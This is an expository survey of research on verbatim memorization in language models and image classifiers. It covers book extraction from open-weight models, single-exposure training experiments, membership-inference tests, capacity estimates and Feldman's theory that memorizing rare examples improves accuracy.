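Popular books are the main natural case of text with many partial copies. Websites quote famous passages, reviewers reprint extracts, and pirated editions differ in spelling and layout. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

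The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, took 100 tokens from each position, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens when prompted with the first 50. They counted a continuation as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one extractable continuation. High coverage means that someone with the right prompts could extract the book in pieces, not that the model would generate the whole book in one go.

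Most models had memorized little of most books. About 0.6% of random sequences from Books3 were extractable from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but memorization varied widely between books. The model's coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. It had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and almost none of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*.

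The next table compares two books on three models trained on Books3, using a stricter threshold of at least 1% probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B can also produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* in sequence. The researchers started it with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and finally picks the most probable. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their program supplied the next chapter heading. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the real text, where 1 is a perfect match.

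### Does quotation on the web explain it?

Models memorized some passages because they are widely quoted. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, so Cooper and colleagues used it as a control. They could extract text from only four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These contained widely repeated quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Likewise, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two areas of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that the researchers found in many places online.

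Such quotations can survive deduplication because they are short passages in otherwise different pages. A dataset can also contain much longer extracts from a book. Much of Coates's book first appeared in *The Atlantic*, so the same essay can occur both as a web page and as a chapter.

Short quotations cannot account for the most heavily memorized books, though. Websites would have to quote nearly every page of *Harry Potter* to produce 96% coverage. *Beloved* is better evidence because its famous passages are easy to identify. When Cooper and colleagues increased the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the novel rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Most of the novel was therefore in the model, including long stretches far from the famous lines. The longer prompts alone did not cause the increase, since coverage of a novel published after the model's training cutoff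 stayed at 0% at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice.

The differences between developers are also evidence against quotation as the main cause. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but they covered 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*, compared with Llama's 49%. All three developers could collect the same quotations from the web, so the gap more likely comes from their choices about which books to include, how thoroughly to remove copies and how often to repeat the text. Meta's newer models also generally memorized more of particular books than its older models of similar size.

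Popularity still matters, since the books with the highest coverage are mostly famous. Every book in the study was in Books3, so a single copy of each there cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*. A plausible reason is that the training data held extra complete copies of the famous books. Pirated text files, scans and foreign editions could differ enough to survive deduplication and still reinforce the same sentences, as the altered passages did in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Long extracts and study guides could add to the effect. Some books may also be easier for a model to learn.

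Choosing between these explanations would require counts of how often each passage, including near-copies, appeared in training. Outsiders can't make these counts for Llama 3.1 because Meta has not released its training data. Even a detailed description of the deduplication method may not provide them. The Olmo 3 report describes its pipeline in detail, but its figures for removed documents and strings do not show how many versions of a particular novel remain. For the other developers, even the presence of the books in the training data has only been inferred. Cooper and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek, Qwen and Google's Gemma 2 had trained on at least parts of some of them because the models could reproduce distinctive passages.

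Pythia 12B also trained on Books3, in about one pass through the Pile, and memorized almost none of *Harry Potter*. The Pile also contains web text, so one pass over the book plus some online quotation was not enough for a model of that size to memorize much of it. Llama 3.1 70B is almost six times as large, so comparing the two models doesn't separate the effect of the number of exposures from that of model size.

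### Systems in public use

Coverage figures for downloadable models don't show what a chatbot's users will see, because companies can filter its output. But filters and refusals don't prevent all extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting book text from closed commercial systems as well. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues) reports that fine-tuning commercial models to expand plot summaries made them reproduce up to 85–90% of books outside the fine-tuning data.

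Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes an earlier example from the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper attached a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 reproduced large parts of its articles when prompted with their opening sentences. News stories often appear on many sites with small changes, as Lee and colleagues saw in RealNews, but the exhibit does not show how many copies of each article GPT-4 trained on.

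All of these results come from people who were trying to extract text, so they show that the systems could reproduce it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. That rate depends on both what the model has stored and how often users happen to enter a suitable prompt. For example, if the model continues a passage word for word 0.1% of the time, about ten of every 10,000 people who enter its opening would receive a copy, but the passage might never appear if nobody enters the opening.

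## Whether text that occurs only once is memorized

Most of the text left after deduplication occurs only once. Language models of up to about 7 billion parameters very rarely reproduce a long passage after training on it once, and most apparent cases have another explanation. Training on a passage once still changes a model measurably, and the experiments that detected this don't rule out that a model sometimes memorizes a short string, such as a password, from one page.

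### Rare text that a model can recite

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for rare text that a model had memorized. They drew a million 128-token sequences from the deduplicated Pile and tested them on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given at most 32 tokens of it, produced at least the next 32 exactly. About 9,000 sequences passed. The researchers estimated how common 2,500 of these were by searching a tenth of the dataset for a 16-token piece of each.

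About 94% of the memorized sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. The other 6%, about 150 sequences, were rarer and might have been memorized from very few exposures. This 6% doesn't measure how often the model memorizes rare text, because it is a share of the memorized sequences. The model memorized only 0.9% of the million sequences it was tested on, so the rare memorized ones make up about 0.05% of those tested.

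Huang and colleagues read the rare sequences and sorted all of them into four patterns.

| Pattern | Share | Why one exposure need not explain the recall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt supplies the part that varies | Program code that reuses a name from the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording | A verse from Psalm 91 |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a visible pattern | Rows of consecutive numbers |
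| Composition | 8% | The text combines common pieces in a way the prompt makes clear | Abbreviations followed by their full names |

In the printed examples, a checkpoint saved before training reached the sequence could already produce it or a close variant, so that occurrence wasn't necessary. The variations differ from the other three patterns because the model probably did memorize the psalm, but from other copies that an exact search missed.

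### One exposure in a controlled experiment

The same researchers also tested single exposures directly. They chose 16 passages of 224 tokens published after the Pile's cutoff date and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They resumed training two Pythia models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Each passage appeared once, in the first batch, and training continued for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage 8 to 64 tokens long and recorded the longest correct continuation.

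With 128 sequences in each batch, the larger model's longest correct stretch peaked at an average of only 12 tokens. The peak came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over later updates. Smaller batches led to longer stretches. Each update averages over the whole batch, so a passage has less effect in a larger batch.

Real pretraining is much less favourable to memorization. Pythia's original batches had 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a 224-token passage would have made up about one token in 9,400, compared with one in 128 in this experiment. The researchers also used about twice the original learning rate, which makes each update larger. They conclude that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure.

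This is strong evidence that models do not routinely recite whole paragraphs after one exposure. It is much weaker evidence about rare exceptions, since an average over 16 passages cannot reveal something that happens to one passage in 10,000. It is also weaker evidence about short strings, because a phone number can fit into 12 tokens, although the 12 tokens were the best result from many prompts and probably included easily guessed words. A random account number is more like shuffled text than ordinary prose, and when the researchers randomly shuffled each passage's tokens, the longest correct stretch fell to about five tokens, regardless of batch size or model size.

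### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorized text into three categories. Recitation covers sequences with more than five copies in the training data. Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a simple pattern, either a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers. Recollection covers the remaining memorized sequences, which have at most five copies and follow neither pattern.

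They applied these categories to a public list of the sequences that the deduplicated Pythia models had memorized, according to the 32-token test described earlier. In every model, most of these sequences were recitations, but the share of recollections rose from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). The total amount of memorized text also rose with size, so the number of recollected sequences grew faster than their share.

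A recollected sequence could have had about seven exposures rather than one, because the category allows up to five copies and the deduplicated models went through their data about 1.45 times. The filter for predictable text catches only two kinds of pattern. Much of the recollected code follows other templates, and the recollected prose is often legal or religious. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models learned small differences between versions, such as different translations of scripture. Huang and colleagues would probably class many of these sequences as templates or variations. The 11.34% is therefore better read as an upper limit on that model's memory of rare text than as an estimate.

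An extra copy raised the chance of memorization for text with five or fewer copies, but made little difference for text that already had more. Text with rare tokens was less likely to be memorized. This gives some protection to pages full of unusual names, but not necessarily to a phone number, since digits are common tokens.

### How recollected text survives training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* examines why models retain some rare sequences learned from a few exposures, when the rest of training ought to erase many of them. The researchers compared 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with two control groups of the same size, which the models had not memorized, and excluded code and repeating patterns. At each saved checkpoint of a Pythia model, they simulated a training update and calculated how much each part of the update would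 raise or lower the loss on a given sequence.

The alignment score measures how directly a weight update lowers a sequence's loss. A score of 1 means the update moves the weights in exactly the direction that lowers the loss fastest, 0 means it has no effect on the loss, and a negative score means it raises the loss. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on a sequence itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Training on other text scored below zero for recited sequences and near zero for recollected ones.

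The researchers infer that other training keeps overwriting recited text, so the model needs more copies to restore it, while recollected text survives because other updates barely affect it. If so, a developer cannot rely on later training to erase rare text that a model has memorized.

The timing suggests a less worrying explanation, that the model learned to predict the recollected sequences from other text, as it would with templates and variations. The loss on these sequences had separated from the loss on the controls by about step 1,000, when the model had processed around 2 billion tokens, or at most about 1% of its dataset. Most sequences with five copies or fewer would not have appeared by then, so their own copies could not explain the separation. The model would also retain such sequences well through later training, because other documents keep reinforcing the same patterns.

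The groups are too small to settle this. The researchers also could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they drew from the list of memorized text, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such differences can change whether the model recalls a sequence exactly, so exact recall is an unstable measure for borderline cases.

### What larger models might change

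After excluding predictable text and near-copies, Huang and colleagues found no clear case of a model reproducing a long passage after one exposure. Their largest model was small by current standards, and some of their other results suggest that better models need fewer exposures. When they inserted new passages at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 of training, the later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

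A better model can already predict more of a passage, so it has less to learn from each exposure. Huang and colleagues looked at 2,000 tokens from sequences the 160-million-parameter model had memorized. A control model that had never trained on those sequences predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly. The larger this share, the fewer tokens a model has to store to recall a passage exactly. The effect should be strongest for ordinary prose, but later checkpoints generally memorized longer stretches of shuffled text too.

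Developers of larger models also tend to use bigger batches and more data, both of which reduce each passage's influence on the model. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger in a current frontier model. Results for text may not carry over to other kinds of model, since Imagen reproduced three unusual images that had no duplicates in its dataset. However, training may have used each of those images more than once.

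### What a model learns from one document

Weaker forms of memory are much easier to find. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each with about 112 million parameters and each on roughly half a million documents. For each document, they could compare about 100 models that trained on it with about 300 that did not.

In RealNews, only 0.5% of documents kept a counterfactual memorization score below 0.1 throughout training, and 85% never rose above 0.2. A score of 0.2 means the model predicts 20 more of every 100 tokens correctly if the document was in its training set. A long tail of documents scored higher, including an old news report printed entirely in capital letters (0.65) and a story about a suspended school student in Texas (0.28). The highest-scoring documents were mostly text with unusual formatting or several languages, followed by reports of particular events.

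Deduplication would leave most of the highly memorized documents in place. Just under 2% of the documents had a near-duplicate, and those with many near-duplicates tended to have low memorization scores.

Each of these documents occurred only once in the dataset, but the models saw it 60 times because Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs. The models began to overfit after about five. The scores therefore show what a small model can retain from a unique document after 60 exposures. They rose steadily with the number of epochs, so they would have been much lower after one.

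Zhang and colleagues found the highest scores in unusual text, while Prashanth and colleagues found that rare tokens made exact recall less likely. Both findings can be true. A model that has never seen an unusual document predicts it badly, so training on that document can improve its predictions more. Exact recall requires getting every token right, and a model is more likely to get rare tokens wrong. But Zhang and colleagues' scores were low for the hardest documents, because even the models trained on them could not learn them.

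### Membership tests after one epoch

Training for a single epoch comes closer to a single exposure. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on parts of C4. They used a test called LiRA, which compares the target model's loss on each text with the losses of many reference models, some trained on that text and some not. Most earlier tests on language models made no such comparison, so they might have failed because their methods were weak.

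The stronger test worked, but not well. In the main comparison, the researchers trained each model for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter. The chance that the test ranked a training text above a text the model had not seen was at most 0.70, and for the 1-billion-parameter model it was 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The test was more accurate when training texts were repeated, scoring 0.74 on a model that went through half the data twice, compared with 0.62 on a model of the same size that went through all of it once.

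Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the most recognizable texts could be extracted. They took the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently labelled as training data for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were in the training set, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They then prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable training text, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which implies a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. A model can therefore retain enough of a text for a test to detect that it was in the training set, even when extracting the text is impractical.

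C4 still contains some duplicates, so a few of these texts appeared more than once in training. This would make the test look like slightly stronger evidence about truly unique text than it is.

### One document in an official training run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of one exposure more precisely. They used OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 50 billion while gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. Banaei and colleagues repeated this second stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. They could then compare their model with the institute's released model, which was nearly identical but had not seen those documents.

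The researchers arranged the candidate documents in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. For each of these pairs, they inserted the chosen document once, after checking that neither document shared 40 or more consecutive words with the earlier training data.

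One exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to the paired document that was not inserted, making each token about 2% more likely on average. The inserted document gained more than the other one in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real and widespread. But exact reproduction of a 50-token passage would become only about three times as likely, which would still be negligible if the probability was negligible before.

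Some scientific papers were inserted into the training data more than once. The next table shows the average gain for these papers and what it would mean for a 50-token passage if all tokens gained equally. The last column shows how many of the inserted papers the membership test found when it was set to wrongly flag 1% of the papers that were not inserted.

| Times inserted | Gain in log-probability per token | Increase in probability of a 50-token passage | Papers found |
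|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | about 3 times | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | about 7 times | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | about 55 times | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | about 2,900 times | 79% |

The gain per token grew in proportion to the number of exposures, but its effect on exact copying compounds from token to token. This helps explain why unique text is so much harder to extract than repeated text. The detection rates are rough because each exposure count above one had only about 100 pairs.

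For the main set of single exposures, the test ranked an inserted document above one that had not been inserted 77% of the time. With a single threshold for all types of document, it found only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. If one candidate in 500 were in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Short forum posts were easier to detect, and a threshold set only for them found 52%. These results use the twin, which no outside attacker would have. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing, but using another official run with the data in a different order as the reference worked almost as well as using the twin.

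Groups of documents are far easier to detect than single documents. With 13 well-matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the inserted documents. A publisher could therefore find good evidence that a developer trained a model on its archive, even if it couldn't prove this for any particular article.

Training on one text also changes predictions for similar ones, so without well-matched comparison documents it would be easy to mistake a general improvement for memory of one text. Most of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers on arXiv. Other arXiv papers, which were never inserted, gained 0.0421 per token over the twin, almost twice the effect of inserting a particular paper once.

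The trace also faded. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%. By the end, early and late documents had similar effects because the higher learning rate at the start had given the early ones a larger initial effect. This similarity depends on the learning-rate schedule and might not hold in other training runs. The training that turned the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

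As with the phone number on the software page, a small average can hide complete recall of a short string. Over a document of 4,096 tokens, 0.0221 per token adds up to about 90 units of log-probability, and raising the probability of a random seven-digit number from one in ten million to nearly 1 takes only 16. Neither Banaei and colleagues' averages nor Wei and colleagues' single insertions show whether the model completely recalled a short string.

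### How much the weights can hold

A model can memorize only a limited amount of text. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could retain.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, this is

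$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\times3.6\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.002\ \text{bits per token}$$

A seven-digit phone number takes about 23 bits to store. The model's capacity is limited, and some of it must go to grammar and general knowledge, so the model cannot memorize everything.

But training does not spread the capacity evenly, so a limit on the total does not rule out memorization of a particular page. One percent of the capacity would be enough for 12 million phone numbers. If a 50-token passage takes 150 bits, or three bits per token, the whole capacity could hold about 190 million such passages, even though they would make up only about 0.06% of the training data.

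A model's capacity does not indicate how much it learns from one exposure. It can have enough capacity to store a phone number and still not memorize it after seeing it once, because a single update changes the weights too little.

The limit suggests that most traces of single documents must fade or overlap. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 0.0009 bits per token. Banaei and colleagues' average gain of 0.0221 equals 0.032 bits per token, about 35 times as much. If the capacity estimate applies to their model, it could not keep a separate trace that strong for every document in its training data, which fits the fading they observed.

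### Is rare text safe in practice?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have overstated the privacy risk from verbatim memorization. They write that exact copying of pretraining data, especially data that appeared fewer than four times, has been shown "not to pose significant privacy, security, or copyright risks". Their reasons are that pretraining uses large batches, few epochs and varied data, and that membership tests perform poorly. They exclude fine-tuning from this claim, since its smaller datasets and repeated epochs make memorization a real concern, as experiments described earlier also found.

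The source cited for the claim about fewer than four appearances is Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack on GPT-2. That attack extracted training data, so it is an odd source for a claim that the risk is small. Its best-known examples of rare text are random-looking strings that each appeared on a single page. But each string appeared around 120 times or more, so these examples cannot show what happens below four appearances.

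Huang and colleagues' results support the claim better, and Mireshghallah and Li correctly cite them as evidence that exact extraction usually requires substantial repetition. But Huang and colleagues tested only one exposure and then 20 or more, so their results do not establish a safe limit at four. Mireshghallah and Li also cite the same work for the idea that models memorize less as their command of language improves late in training, but Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints generally memorized longer stretches.

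The newer membership studies partly support the position. Even strong tests can rarely identify with confidence a document that appeared only once in training. But the studies also show that poor results from older tests did not mean the models had retained nothing, and that the evidence becomes strong when an investigator combines a dozen or more well-matched documents.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a significant risk. The chance that a model can recite any one page after a single exposure appears to be tiny, but training sets are so large that many pages can still be affected. If a model could recite something private from one in a million of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool, that would be about 9,700 documents. An experiment with 16 passages, or even 4,832, would very probably miss an effect that rare.

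This concern has practical importance for short secrets such as passwords and access keys. Mireshghallah and Li report that a December 2024 Common Crawl archive contained about 12,000 that still worked, of which 63% appeared on more than one page. The other 4,400 or so appeared on only one page, so deduplication would not remove them as repeats. Their presence in training data does not show that any model learned them. But if a model did, tests that require 32 or 50 exact tokens could easily miss it, and an attacker would need only the password or key itself.

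Mireshghallah and Li mainly argue that AI agents that handle private documents deserve more attention from privacy researchers. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that nearly half were about leaks of training data, while only 2% were about leaks through such agents. Their argument doesn't depend on the risk of memorization being zero, so one can agree with it and still think the evidence is too thin to call text with fewer than four exposures safe.

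## The argument that rare examples must be memorized for accuracy

The studies described so far mostly treat the memorization of rare examples as a defect to be removed. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that for many kinds of data, a model that doesn't memorize the examples it has seen only once will make more mistakes on new data than it has to.

His argument concerns classifiers, which assign one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "bird" or "plane" to a photograph. Classifiers commonly get 95–100% of their training examples right but only 50–80% of new ones. The training examples include mislabelled images, which a model can fit only by memorizing the wrong labels. Standard networks reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, even when all the labels are random. On most benchmarks, the most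 accurate classifiers fit nearly all of their training data, including the mistakes, although under the usual theory this is overfitting and should be prevented by limiting the model's complexity.

### A population of common and rare kinds

The label "bird" covers many subpopulations, such as different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of all bird photographs, a pattern called a long tail. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, so the hundredth is a hundred times rarer than the first.

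In the simplest version of Feldman's model, all examples of a kind are identical and share one label. Each of the *N* kinds gets a frequency drawn at random from a fixed list, called the prior, and the frequencies are scaled to add up to 1. A learning algorithm can use the prior, which gives the number of common and rare kinds to expect, but not which kinds are common or rare. The labels are also random, and in the most important case, the labels of other kinds give little help in guessing the label of a new one. The algorithm receives *n* labelled examples, drawn independently from the population, and produces a classifier. The algorithm's error is the probability that this classifier mislabels a new example, averaged over these random choices.

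If a kind never appears among the *n* examples, the algorithm can only guess its label. If a kind appears 50 times, it is clearly common enough to matter. Kinds that appear once are difficult because the algorithm cannot tell from a single example how common they are. Such a kind may have a frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case remembering its label will help with about one in every *n* future examples. It may also be so rare that it will practically never occur again, in which case remembering its label is useless.

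### Memorizing a label

Feldman defines how far an algorithm *A* memorizes the label of example *i* in a dataset *S* as

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is its label in the dataset, *h* is the trained classifier, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example *i*. For example, if classifiers always label a photograph correctly when trained on it, but do so 10% of the time when not trained on it, the photograph's score is 0.9. Counterfactual memorization, the measure Zhang and colleagues used for documents, has the same form.

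The average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images and 76% of new images right therefore has an average score of about 0.24. The definition also implies that an algorithm must memorize an example to fit it reliably if it would be unlikely to predict the label after training on only the other examples. If it would have a 10% chance of getting the label right without the example, fitting it reliably requires a score of about 0.9.

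The score measures only memorization of the label, so a network can have a high score for a photograph without storing enough information to reconstruct the picture. Later work, however, extends the argument to information about whole examples.

### The cost of not fitting singletons

Feldman's main theorem gives a lower limit on the error of any algorithm. For singletons, which here are kinds that appear exactly once among the *n* examples, it is

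$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that }A\text{ gets wrong}\big]$$

where opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve on this kind of problem. The constant is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency *α* has a probability of $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of appearing exactly once. The formula weights each possible frequency by this probability, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once.

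In the proof, a classifier that mislabels a singleton also mislabels every future example of that kind, which adds the kind's frequency, $\tau_1$ on average, to its error. The algorithm cannot use labels to pick out the less important singletons, because labels and frequencies are independent in the model. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear two or more times. Without labelling errors, the best algorithm fits every training example, and it doesn't need the prior to do so.

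The size of $\tau_1$ depends on which kinds supply the singletons. Kinds much more common than 1/*n* almost always appear several times, while kinds much rarer than 1/*n* seldom appear at all, though enough of them can together supply thousands of singletons. If a substantial share of the population belongs to kinds with frequencies near 1/*n*, $\tau_1$ is of the order of 1/*n*. More exactly, for large *n* it is at least 1/(5*n*) times the share of the population that belongs to kinds with frequencies between 1/(3*n*) and 2/*n*. If instead no kinds have frequencies between some tiny *θ* and a level well above 1/*n*, then $\tau_1$ is at most 2*θ*.

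### The same number of singletons in two populations

Feldman calculates the loss in accuracy for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/*n*. The rarest kind has a frequency of only 0.09/*n*, so fitting a typical singleton improves accuracy about five times as much as fitting one from the rarest kind.

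For comparison, a hypothetical population could have almost no kinds with frequencies near 1/*n*. A thousand equally common kinds make up 83% of it, and 170 million extremely rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a billion, make up the other 17%. In a sample of 50,000, each common kind appears about 41 times, and almost every extremely rare kind that appears does so once, so there are again about 8,500 singletons.

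| | Long-tailed population | Common kinds and freaks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (*n*) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Singletons | about 8,500 | about 8,500 |
| $\tau_1$ | 0.0000094 | 0.000000001 |
| Extra error if all singletons are wrong | 8.0% | 0.00085% |
| Extra error from guessing among ten labels | 7.2% | 0.0008% |

The last two rows show the number of mislabeled singletons multiplied by $\tau_1$. An algorithm that guesses among ten equally likely labels gets nine-tenths of the singletons wrong. In the long-tailed population, the best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new examples belong to kinds missing from the training set and it can only guess their labels. Guessing on the singletons too would raise the error to about 22%. In the other population, ignoring every singleton would have almost no effect on accuracy.

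If the thousand common kinds made up the whole population, each would appear about 50 times, and there would be no singletons to memorize.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the number of examples of each kind. Feldman considers a Zipf distribution over 5,000 kinds with ten labels, and an algorithm whose memorization score can never exceed 0.5. This limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error with 50,000 training examples, and about 3.5 with 10,000. If one dataset contained 50,000 examples from one group of people and 10,000 from another, equally varied group, the same limit would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. This would apply to any technique that limits memorization, including model compression and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a trained model.

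### Why useless examples are memorized too

Feldman also describes a population in which half the examples come from useful kinds, each with a frequency of 1/*n*, and half come from outliers, each with a frequency of 1/*n*². For a sample of *n* = 50,000 examples, the population has 25,000 useful kinds and 1.25 billion kinds of outlier. About 9,200 of the useful kinds and about 25,000 of the outliers would appear exactly once in the sample. An example that is the only one of its kind therefore has only about a 27% chance of being useful, but the algorithm should fit all such examples.

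Suppose the algorithm could fit only half of the 50,000 examples. If it could identify which singletons were freaks, it could leave out all 25,000 of them and lose at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. Given only the prior, it would lose more than 13 points, because it would have to leave out many of the useful singletons.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If the only photograph of a rare duck in a dataset is labelled "plane", and the other examples give no information about this duck, "plane" is still the best guess because most labels are correct. The classifier will then mislabel every duck of this kind, but an algorithm that fits the labels of singletons will be right more often than one that doesn't. Memorizing a mislabelled photograph of a common duck, however, can only do harm, because hundreds of correct labels outweigh the wrong one.

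To allow for labelling errors, Feldman multiplies the error added by each misfitted singleton by the probability that its given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely other label. With ten labels, if a random label replaced the true one in 10% of cases, this difference would be 0.9. The error added by guessing on singletons in the long-tailed example would fall only from 7.2 to about 6.5 percentage points.

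### Training thousands of classifiers to test the theory

Nobody can check the theorem's numbers directly, because the true frequencies of all the kinds in a real dataset can't be observed. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested two of its consequences: memorized examples should improve accuracy, and many of them should each improve predictions for a few particular new examples.

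Feldman and Zhang used ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Calculating memorization scores directly from the definition would mean retraining several times without each image in turn, which would take millions of runs for 50,000 images. They instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other datasets, giving every model a random 70% of the training images. For any image, they could then compare the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They used the same models to estimate the influence of a training image on a test image, which is how much more often models get the test image right if they trained on that training image.

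Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class. Those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, which is the mixture of useful and useless examples that the theory predicts.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6, probably because most random images are easy and the model can do without them. The gap is not large, but if memorized examples were mostly noise, removing them should have hurt accuracy less than removing random ones.

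Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that influenced the model's accuracy on a test image of the same class. Each training image needed a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
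| Test images matched to only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The last row matters most for the theory because its test images each depend on a single training example. MNIST has few pairs, as expected for a dataset with little variety and many examples of each digit. It resembles the population with only common kinds.

On CIFAR-100, they retrained without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the dataset. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the matched test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Each removed training image therefore improved accuracy almost exclusively on the few test images that matched it.

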